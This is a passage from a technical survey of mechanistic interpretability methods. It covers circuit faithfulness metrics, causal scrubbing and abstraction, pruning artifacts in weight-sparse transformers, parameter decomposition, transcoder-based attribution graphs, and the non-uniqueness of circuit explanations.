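The faithfulness formula averages over inputs before comparing the circuit with the network, so a circuit that scores 1 can still disagree with the network on individual inputs. For example, if the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 2, the circuit's are 2 and 4, and the baseline is zero, the circuit scores 1. The logit difference also covers only two tokens. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) recommends comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and finds that circuits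 from several earlier methods do poorly by that standard.

Judging a circuit also depends on whether it is meant to do the task well or to behave like the network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) scores these separately. One score is higher the more strongly a circuit favours the right answer, and the other is best when the circuit favours that answer exactly as strongly as the network does. On sentences that mention Mary three times, the circuit for names favoured "Mary" much more strongly than the whole network did, so it did the task better than the network but explained the network poorly. The difference matters most for behaviour nobody wants, because an explanation then has to reproduce the network's mistakes.

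A good completeness score is weak evidence on its own, because a network with many parts missing usually fails anyway. In *Query Circuits* (2025), networks without their circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two sets of multiple-choice questions, but so did random selections of connections.

Wang and colleagues originally proposed a stricter version of completeness: the circuit and the whole network should still behave alike after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. In the OR case, removing A takes the circuit's output to 0 but leaves the network's at 1. There are too many subsets to test them all, and testing a small sample can be unreliable, so Chen and colleagues, like several groups before them, removed the whole circuit once instead.

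### Swapping in activations that should be equivalent

An explanation usually describes what information each unit carries as well as which units matter. This implies that some activations are interchangeable. If the only information a neuron passes to later layers is whether the text is in French, replacing its activation on one French text with its activation on any other French text should not change the network's output.

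Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and others proposed in 2022, is a test based on this idea. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, summarise it as two requirements:

- If the explanation treats two values of a unit as meaning the same thing, swapping one for the other should not change the behaviour.
- If the explanation treats a unit as irrelevant, replacing its value with any value it takes on ordinary text should not change the behaviour.

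Mean ablation sets each supposedly irrelevant unit to its average value, so it doesn't test whether the unit's other values would change the answer. Suppose the circuit favours the right answer by 0.5, and a supposedly irrelevant unit adds 1 to that margin on half of all texts and subtracts 1 on the other half. The unit's average contribution is 0, so mean ablation leaves the right answer ahead. Replacing the unit's value with one from a randomly chosen text would make the answer wrong half the time.

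Causal abstraction also checks that activations with *different* meanings have the right effects. It compares the network with a simpler algorithm that supposedly describes it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs are equal and whether the last two are equal, then outputs "yes" if both checks give the same result. In a small neural network that does the same task, one pair of neurons corresponds to the first check. If the first two inputs are equal, both neurons are at 0, and if those inputs differ, one neuron is at 1.

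Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0. The first two are equal and the last two are not, so the output is "no". A researcher replaces the values of the first pair of neurons with their values from a run whose inputs began with 1, 0. In the algorithm, this corresponds to changing the first check to "not equal". Both checks then agree, so the output should become "yes". If the network's output changes in the same way, the neurons play the role described in the explanation. Values from a run that began with 0, 1 should have the same effect, because those inputs also differ, even though the other neuron in the pair is active.

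The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this works for every such change. In symbols,

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L_i$ is the network after change $i$, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the corresponding change, and $\tau$ translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. This condition is much stricter than requiring the same answers. An algorithm that looked up the right output for each of the 16 possible inputs would always answer correctly, but would have no step corresponding to the first pair of neurons.

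### Small circuits in weight-sparse transformers

Networks trained to be simple may be the most promising place to look for faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in their sparsest models. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

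To find a circuit, the researchers used a pruning procedure that searches for the smallest set of units that can do a task to a required standard, usually a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. The units are very small, such as one neuron or one number that a layer reads from the residual stream. The procedure holds everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training text.

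The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predict text equally well. They were sufficient for the tasks and also seemed necessary, since performance collapsed when Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

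Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. This implies that the model will make mistakes on long lists. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket over 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues found that the complete, unpruned model failed this way on long nested lists, as did similarly capable dense models. This is better evidence than the circuit's score, because the explanation predicted a flaw in the original network that the pruning procedure had not searched for.

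Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the best models. They also say their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Units often couldn't be reduced to a few interchangeable values, and in early experiments it was much harder to find circuits that still worked when irrelevant units took values from other texts. But they thought mean ablation was unlikely to make a circuit look better than it was, because unusual activations should usually harm performance.

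### Pruning can solve a nonsense task

That expectation may be wrong when a procedure searches for the ablations that work best. In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows program repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories. On two tasks involving names and pronouns, the weight-sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only some of the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

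The researcher then invented a nonsense task in which the right answer after a phrase such as "when Leo cried," was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The models had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 units that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary version, which asks for "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 units is still very few for a task the network doesn't perform.

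Circuits for real tasks also worked differently from the original network. In the original model, one attention head attended strongly from the last word to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and it detected the gender only because the remaining units responded to little except names. Pruning also changed what other units responded to. One responded positively to male names in the original model but negatively to female names in the circuit, and another separated questions from statements only in the circuit. Anyone who labelled these units from the circuit would have misdescribed the original network.

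The most serious failure involved sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun matching the gender of the first name, here "him". All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The second rule always fails when both names have the same gender. On such sentences, the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points, 77 reached the required loss, and many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched.

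These results don't apply directly to the circuits Gao and colleagues found. The replication used zero ablation, which usually gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation. The researcher later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful, and with it even the pronoun task needed about 100 units. Gao and colleagues also checked three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The replication therefore gives more reason to doubt the sizes of automatically pruned circuits, including the 16-fold difference, than to doubt the circuit for counting brackets.

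### How removing units can create a circuit

Pruning involves choosing which units to remove as well as which to keep, so it can produce a circuit that the network does not use. Suppose three units affect an answer. Unit T contributes 2. Units A and B always cancel each other, and on this input they contribute 2 and −2, so the whole network's output is 2.

| Proposed circuit | Output with all other units removed | Faithfulness | Completeness | Output if some of the other units are put back |
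|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| T, A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 | no other units |

All three circuits have perfect scores. The circuit containing only A is the most misleading, because B always cancels A's effect in the intact network. A appears to explain the answer only because the ablation removed both B and T. A large network has many units that push an output in opposite directions, so a search can keep the units that favour almost any chosen answer and remove those that oppose it. This would explain how pruning could solve the nonsense task, though the replication did not test this explanation.

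Normalisation can also make a pruned circuit seem to explain more than it does, because it amplifies whatever remains when an ablation shortens the residual stream. A circuit that keeps only a tenth of the support for the right answer can seem to provide all of it if the stream also shrinks to a tenth of its length. In the replication, holding the normalisation divisors at their original values made the circuits much larger. Even then, the circuits were not reliably faithful. They did better on sentences with two names of the same gender in a larger model but worse in a smaller one.

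The last column of the table suggests a better test. If the units outside a circuit don't matter, removing any combination of them, fully or partly, should not change the output. Putting B back beside A changes the output from 2 to 0, so A fails as an explanation. T also fails, because an explanation must include the fact that A and B cancel to pass this test. Only the circuit with all three units passes.

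### Decomposing weights under random and adversarial ablation

Parameter decomposition builds this test into the search for the units themselves. Instead of starting with neurons or features, it writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece measures how much of direction $v_c$ is present in its input and writes a proportional amount of direction $u_c$ to its output. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. A second network estimates how important each piece is on a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. A test may then scale each piece by any amount between its importance and 1, so a piece with an importance of 0 may be removed entirely. Training adjusts the pieces and importance values to keep the output the same under all such changes, with as few important pieces per input as possible.

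Trying every combination is impossible, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) chooses the amounts at random during training. Because random choices will rarely include the most damaging combination, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary, a procedure that adjusts the amounts step by step to change the output as much as possible.

They give an extreme example of what the stricter test is meant to prevent. One could invent a separate piece for each text in the training data, built to give exactly the network's output on that text and called important for that text alone. With all the other pieces removed, this decomposition would reproduce the network's output perfectly on every training text, but it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works or what it will do on new text. It fails the stricter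 test because putting back some of the pieces made for other texts would disturb the output.

The same requirement affects whether explanations can be combined. Suppose pieces $S_1$ explain the output on one input and $S_2$ explain it on another. If unimportant pieces can be present or absent without any effect, the combined set $S_1 \cup S_2$ gives the right output on both inputs. One could then merge explanations of single inputs into explanations of whole behaviours, and eventually of the network. This isn't guaranteed for ordinary circuits, because the units in one may interfere with those in another.

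Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 pieces in regular use, of which 205 were important for an average token. The original model's loss was 2.71. Randomly ablating unimportant pieces raised it to 2.84, and keeping only the important pieces raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for importance. The original model had reached a loss in that range after only 8% to 12% of its training.

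The decomposition was less robust against the adversary. The table shows the KL divergence, which measures how far the changed model's predictions are from the original's, where 0 means no difference.

| Steps the adversary took | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore change the output completely. Bushnaq and colleagues think the method should become more robust, but they don't want it to withstand every attack. An adversary could change the answer by choosing the right combination of thousands of pieces that each have a tiny effect, and listing all of them would make the explanation too long to be useful. They suggest requiring robustness to the ablations people are likely to perform. This seems reasonable for explaining typical behaviour,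 but a guarantee would also have to cover any rare combinations whose effects an input could produce.

A faithful list of pieces also doesn't explain how they work together. The graphs that Bushnaq and colleagues drew show how strongly one piece influences another on a given input, but to calculate the model's output, one would also need to know how the pieces interact in each neuron's nonlinear function.

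### Replacement models and attribution graphs

Parameter decomposition keeps the original architecture, but a replacement model uses a different one that researchers hope will be easier to interpret. Many replacement models are made of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains, a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a set of activations, whereas a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and is trained to approximate its output. The transcoder can therefore replace the MLP's calculation.

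Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders to study language models at Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP there and in every later layer. If $a^{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

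where each matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds what the features at one layer write to another. In an 18-layer model, replacing all the MLPs with the largest transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged in 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on easy text.

This match is too poor for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a *local* replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's real output and the transcoder's imitation, and add these differences back as error terms. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

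With these values fixed, the total input to a feature is a simple sum. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of all the direct paths between them. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows that lead from the words of the prompt, through the features, to the predicted token. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" supporting features for the letters D, A and G. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so a pruning step keeps the most influential ones. It typically removes about 90% of the units while losing around 20% of the behaviour explained.

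The exact match comes from the error terms, so it doesn't show that the transcoder works like the MLPs. Suppose an MLP writes 5 in some direction and the transcoder writes 4.2. The error term adds the missing 0.8. If the prompt changed, the MLP might write 3, but the error term would still add 0.8, because it is a fixed number recorded on the original prompt.

Error terms contain whatever the transcoder failed to learn, including concepts for which it has no feature. These terms matter most on text unlike the transcoder's training data. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was error, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Someone interested in safety would most want an explanation for unusual requests like this one.

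Fixing the attention weights hides another part of the computation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt".

To test whether a graph is faithful, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature and compare the effects in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects point in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). They differ more over further layers, especially in size. A graph is therefore more reliable about one step than about a long chain of steps, and Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, other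 groups have since built such graphs for several open models and reproduced many of the findings.

Gao and colleagues used a weight-sparse transformer as the replacement, training it alongside a dense model with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. They changed the sparse model's representation of which quotation mark had opened a string, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. This suggests that the two models represent the mark in corresponding ways, but not that they do the rest of the task by the same steps.

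### Two steps rewritten as one

A replacement model can give the right output on every possible input and still misrepresent the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew how it worked. The network has four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and determines whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* also differs from *d*. The first layer compares the inputs within each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results.

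The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but all eight of its active features were in the first layer, where they worked as a lookup table. Four of them each recognised one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. The real network uses two steps, and it can no longer give the answer if the second layer's neuron is removed. Anyone reading the transcoder would conclude that the network gets from the inputs to the answer in one step. An ordinary transcoder for each layer, trained on the same data, recovered both steps.

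Training favours the shortcut because a common penalty depends on the overall length of everything a feature writes, across all layers. One feature that writes to two layers therefore incurs a smaller penalty than two features that write to one layer each. The same arithmetic favours a single "blue square" feature in a sparse autoencoder, and here it favours merging steps that the network performs one after another.

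Merging can be useful when several layers only strengthen the same signal. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder combined these into features at the first layer. But Ameisen and colleagues noticed that the merged graph hid a possible interaction in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The graph alone doesn't show whether the transcoder has removed a repetition or a step in the reasoning.

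The choice of transcoder can change the whole explanation of a real language model's behaviour. Gemma-2-2B has learned the text of the MIT software licence and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With a transcoder for each layer, the graph showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features for words about selling. With a cross-layer transcoder, the answer seemed to come almost directly from the individual words of the licence, as if the model had only memorised it. Weakening the general verb features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that it can't have memorised. This favours the explanation from the single-layer transcoders, but nobody knows the model's real computation here, so that explanation could also be misleading.

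People disagree about whether such differences matter if the answers are right. Lange, one of the researchers behind the toy network, argues that faithfulness requires more than correct answers on new inputs. One program can multiply by repeated addition and another by the method taught in schools. Both give the correct answer for any pair of numbers, but a description of how one works would be wrong about the other. Others hold that an unfaithful explanation is a problem only when it leads to wrong predictions. The two views disagree less often in practice than in this example, because a replacement model that uses different steps has usually been compared with the original on only a small share of possible inputs and may give different answers on the rest.

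## When several explanations fit equally well

Tests such as faithfulness and completeness score one explanation at a time, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a different explanation would do worse. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value can fit the data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers using standard brain-scan statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

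Suppose an explanation has to answer questions about a network, such as what it will output if someone sets a certain neuron to zero. The explanation's error is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is the mix of questions, $q(\text{network})$ is the true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ gives, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error. Identifiability depends on the questions and the list of candidates as well as on the network.

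### Two pathways that are each enough

The simplest case is the OR combination. In this example, units A and B each copy the network's single input, which is 0 or 1. The table shows how often each possible circuit gives the wrong output when all units outside it are set to zero and the two inputs are equally common.

| Circuit | Normal run | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No units | 50% | 100% | 100% |
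| A | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three circuits pass the usual faithfulness test, shown in the "normal run" column. Choosing the smallest rules out the only complete circuit and leaves A and B tied. Any other criterion that treats the two units alike also leaves them tied, because swapping them doesn't change the network.

Forcing one unit at a time does settle the question. Setting A to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever the input. The circuit containing only B lacks A, so it wrongly predicts 0 when the input is 0. Only the circuit with both units is always right. The two smaller circuits would also have failed the completeness criterion.

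When some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can shorten the list of perfect explanations but not lengthen it, because each one must still answer the old questions. It is hard to know which questions to add. In a large network, two pathways may compensate for each other on some inputs but not on others, and finding interventions that distinguish them is still an open problem.

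### Thousands of explanations for one small network

This happens in trained networks too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits got every answer right with the rest of the network removed.

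They then asked which logic gate, such as AND or OR, each neuron in a circuit could be computing. On average, about 536 interpretations fitted the activations of each circuit's neurons, for a total of about 45,500 across all the circuits. These counts exclude interpretations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1.

A researcher can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be written as "*a* or *b*, but not both", or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", and Méloux and colleagues list 56 such formulas. They tested two algorithms by swapping activations between runs, as in causal abstraction, and both fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. This result is more worrying than finding many circuits that give the right answers, which may happen by luck because XOR has only four possible inputs, since the swaps also test the steps in between.

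As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had only one. Choosing the simplest reading didn't narrow them to one either. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after about four functions. Language models use the same weights for a huge number of tasks, so they might have fewer explanations per task than these networks. However, nobody can count the explanations in a language model.

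### Two circuits for the same task

Researchers can still search a language model for rival circuits, as Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* with GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. They looked for a small set of connections that picks the right name when all other connections are set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two. Both picked the right name every time. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

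How different the circuits look depends on how one measures and searches. The two circuits shared 64% of their attention heads and MLPs, so they differed mainly in how these parts were connected. Without the penalty, two searches produced circuits that shared 18.5% of their connections. With another search method, the least similar pair shared 6% when the circuits only had to rank the right name higher, and 34% when they had to match the network's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The OR case would lead us to expect this, since fewer explanations pass a more demanding test.

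Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of just three connections that picked the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the text to the first MLP, from there to what head L10H7 copies, and from L10H7 to the output. L10H7 is the copy-suppressing head, which lowers the logit of "Mary" in the intact network. It probably succeeds in the circuit because, with nothing to guide its attention, it spreads it evenly and lowers each name's logit according to how often the name occurs. "John" occurs twice, so its logit falls more than that of "Mary". If this is right, the circuit gets the answer in a way that the intact network doesn't.

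### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap pairs of circuits exist. It makes four assumptions:

- There is no normalisation.
- On a given prompt, each connection adds a fixed amount to the logits, whatever the other connections do.
- The network's top answer leads by some margin, and each circuit's logits differ from the network's by less than half of it.
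- Two sets of connections with little overlap make nearly the same total contribution on every prompt.

The last assumption is close to the conclusion. The proof supports it with a counting argument: there are so many possible sets of connections that two of them must have nearly the same totals.

A rough calculation shows that this argument guarantees a match only on a limited number of prompts. The proof counts each head and MLP as one connection, which gives 156 connections in GPT-2 small and about $9 \times 10^{46}$ possible sets. Suppose two sets match on a prompt if their logit differences fall in the same one of 100 intervals. With 23 prompts there are $10^{46}$ possible combinations of intervals, so at least two sets must match on all of them. With 24 prompts there are $10^{48}$, more than the number of sets, so a match is no longer certain. Counting the 32,491 finer connections that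 circuit searches use raises the limit to about 4,900 prompts, still far fewer than a language model can receive.

The counting argument also shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and it is a separate assumption that both resemble the network. The first two assumptions exclude the interactions that make circuits hard to combine in practice. The circuits that Chen and colleagues found are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

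### Different circuits that do the same job

Researchers may find two different circuits for a task even though the network has only one way of doing it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five random words followed by a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again. The model had to produce the sixth word. The words came from one of four groups, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. Three samples for each of these five conditions in each model gave 75 circuits, all found by the same method with fixed settings for each model.

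The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency group shared only 39% of their connections on average, compared with 37% for circuits from different groups. Drawing a new sample therefore changed the circuit almost as much as switching from rare words to common ones.

To see whether the differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections helped on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. If connections were specialised for rare words, for example, they should help mainly with rare words. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered about 99% of the full circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest.

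They also replaced the residual stream at the last word with the stream from another prompt. In all but the smallest model, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same group. The models therefore seem to copy rare and common words in the same way, and each circuit is an incomplete sample of one mechanism.

This conclusion would be weak if the tests couldn't detect two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers either to copy a word from the prompt or to look up a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and lookup on MLPs. Connections found only for one task gave no benefit on the other, so the tests did detect the difference.

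### Different settings, different circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring result by varying the analysis while keeping the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (again choosing between two names) fixed. Mahale varied seven things, including the ablation method, the score used to judge a circuit, the standard it had to meet and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of these circuits shared 4% of their connections.

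Mahale then turned each circuit into a statement like one a company might file under the EU's AI Act, saying which layers mattered most and roughly how large the circuit was. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to many parts in the early layers, and the next (28%) to a few parts in the late layers. Even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in which layers mattered most. For random circuits of matching sizes, 38% did, so the search's results are not purely random.

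The circuits also got different examples right. Two circuits both succeeded or both failed on 60.3% of examples, compared with about 59.7% expected by chance given their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale concludes that these circuits are not interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism, and presents this as an answer to the Pythia study.

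### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies compared very different collections of circuits.

| | Pythia circuits | GPT-2 small circuits |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | The words in the prompts | Seven choices in the analysis |
| Method and ablation | Fixed | Varied |
| Connections per circuit | 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000, a third of them with 10 |
| Accuracy | 88% to 96%, without the smallest model | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
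| Agreement on single examples | 78% to 93%, without the smallest model | 60% |

All the circuits for a given Pythia model had to pass the same test, while Mahale changed the test. A circuit chosen to preserve the logit difference could differ from one chosen to preserve all the probabilities, even if each test had exactly one best circuit. The GPT-2 results therefore show that the circuit one finds depends on how one looks for it, which is a broader problem than non-identifiability.

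There is a sign of the same problem in the Pythia study, where circuits from different methods were also not interchangeable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used another search method to find circuits of the same size, those circuits recovered at most 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with at least 79% for the original method.

Many of the GPT-2 circuits also could barely do the task. With two names to choose from, 51% accuracy is almost guessing, and two circuits that guess will agree only by chance. Guessing can't fully explain the low agreement, though, because kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the more accurate circuits.

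The Pythia circuits agree with each other on 78% to 93% of examples, which is about what we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Two such circuits would agree on 79% of examples if each were right 88% of the time, and on 92% if each were right 96% of the time. The evidence for one shared mechanism comes from the added connections and the swapped activations, not from this agreement.

The studies are compatible because a model can have one way of doing a task while the circuits extracted from it leave out different parts and make different mistakes. The intact models rarely fail at these tasks, so most of the mistakes probably come from the extraction.

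### Whether "not unique" means "not understood"

A network can be understood even when several explanations fit it equally well. Someone who knows that A and B are each enough in the OR network understands it completely, even though three circuits pass the usual test. Reporting only one of those circuits as the answer, for example by saying that the network uses A, is a guess. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that passed.

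Several explanations can also be equally good. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations describe different quantities but predict the same motions, and having both is an advantage. On this view, rival explanations of a network are harmless as long as they agree on every input of interest.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a stricter standard, under which two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To test this without naming the algorithm, they alter parts of each network that don't matter for the task, then check whether the altered versions' activations are as similar to the other network's as to their own network's. On the task with two names, GPT-2 models matched each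 other with an average score of 0.73 out of 1, and Pythia models with 0.92. The average between the two families was only 0.13, although both can do the task. But the test requires knowing in advance which parts don't matter, and that depends on which circuit is used.

An explanation that matches the network's output on every input is enough for predicting that output, but not for changing the network. In the OR network, the circuit with only A and the circuit with both units give the same output on every input. Someone who trusts the smaller circuit and wants to stop the behaviour will remove only A, and the behaviour will continue through B.

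People also rarely know that two explanations agree on every input, only that they agreed on the inputs tested. If two explanations differ on one input in 1,000, a test of 225 random inputs, the number used for each Pythia circuit, will miss the difference about 80% of the time. A larger test may not help if its inputs all share some pattern. For example, the pronoun circuits that failed when both names had the same gender had passed on sentences where the genders always differed.

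We can choose between such explanations by running the network on inputs for which they predict different outputs. If the three-connection circuit works by counting names, it should prefer "John" in sentences that mention Mary three times and John twice. The intact network still prefers "Mary" in most of these sentences.

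## Whether knowledge of parts predicts behaviour on new inputs

That test was possible because Nainani and colleagues had already run the network on sentences that mention Mary three times. An explanation is useful for prediction only if it gives the right answer before the network has run.

### Two kinds of prediction

Most predictions in interpretability research are about interventions, such as removing an attention head. Predicting what the unmodified network will do on an unfamiliar input is usually harder.

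In the sentence about the store, the made-up head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A researcher who knows this can roughly predict the effect of removing the head without understanding the other heads, because the rest of the network still runs and computes the rest of the answer. To predict the answer to a new kind of sentence, the researcher has to know whether head A still does the same thing, which other units become active, and how their contributions combine. The researcher can't run the network on the new sentence to find out, because that would produce the answer they are trying to predict.

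Being able to predict a model's behaviour from its activations doesn't guarantee being able to predict what changing them will do. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that refuses harmful requests. If some activations differ between refusals and other replies, one can use them to tell whether the model is refusing, but they may not cause the refusal. Changing them can show whether they do, at least on the prompts tested. Predicting behaviour on new inputs requires only an association between activations and behaviour, but that association has to hold on inputs where nobody has checked it.

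### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the researcher predicts the output before seeing it. The three-step rule for names did not predict an output when both names were repeated, and someone who already knows that the network ranks "Mary" above the other name can easily invent a fourth step to match.

The prediction also has to beat a baseline that uses only the network's behaviour. If a network answers 90% of new questions correctly, someone who always predicts "correct" will be right 90% of the time. A stronger baseline would use the network's answers to similar questions, or the probability it gives to its own answer.

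The new inputs must differ from the ones used to build the explanation. Otherwise, the test will miss failures like that of the pronoun circuits when the input has two names of the same gender.

Gao and colleagues found a bracket-counting circuit and used it to predict, correctly, that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. This comes close to showing that knowing a network's parts helps people predict its behaviour on new inputs. But dense models of similar ability made the same mistakes, so someone could have made the same prediction just by testing one of those models.

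### Predicting which rule a model has learned

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* describes a more systematic attempt. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is valid. Two rules fitted all the training strings. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires every closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it belongs to. Both rules accept "(()())" and reject "(()". The rules disagree only on strings like "())(", which the models never saw in training.

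Every model was at least 99% accurate on familiar strings. On the strings where the rules disagree, some models accepted all of them, as the counting rule requires, and others rejected most.

To predict which models would do which, the researchers looked at attention on familiar strings only. They searched for heads that, at the end of a string, distinguish positions where the string so far has more closing than opening brackets from positions where it doesn't. A head qualified if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Among two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. About a third of the models that did so had no such head.

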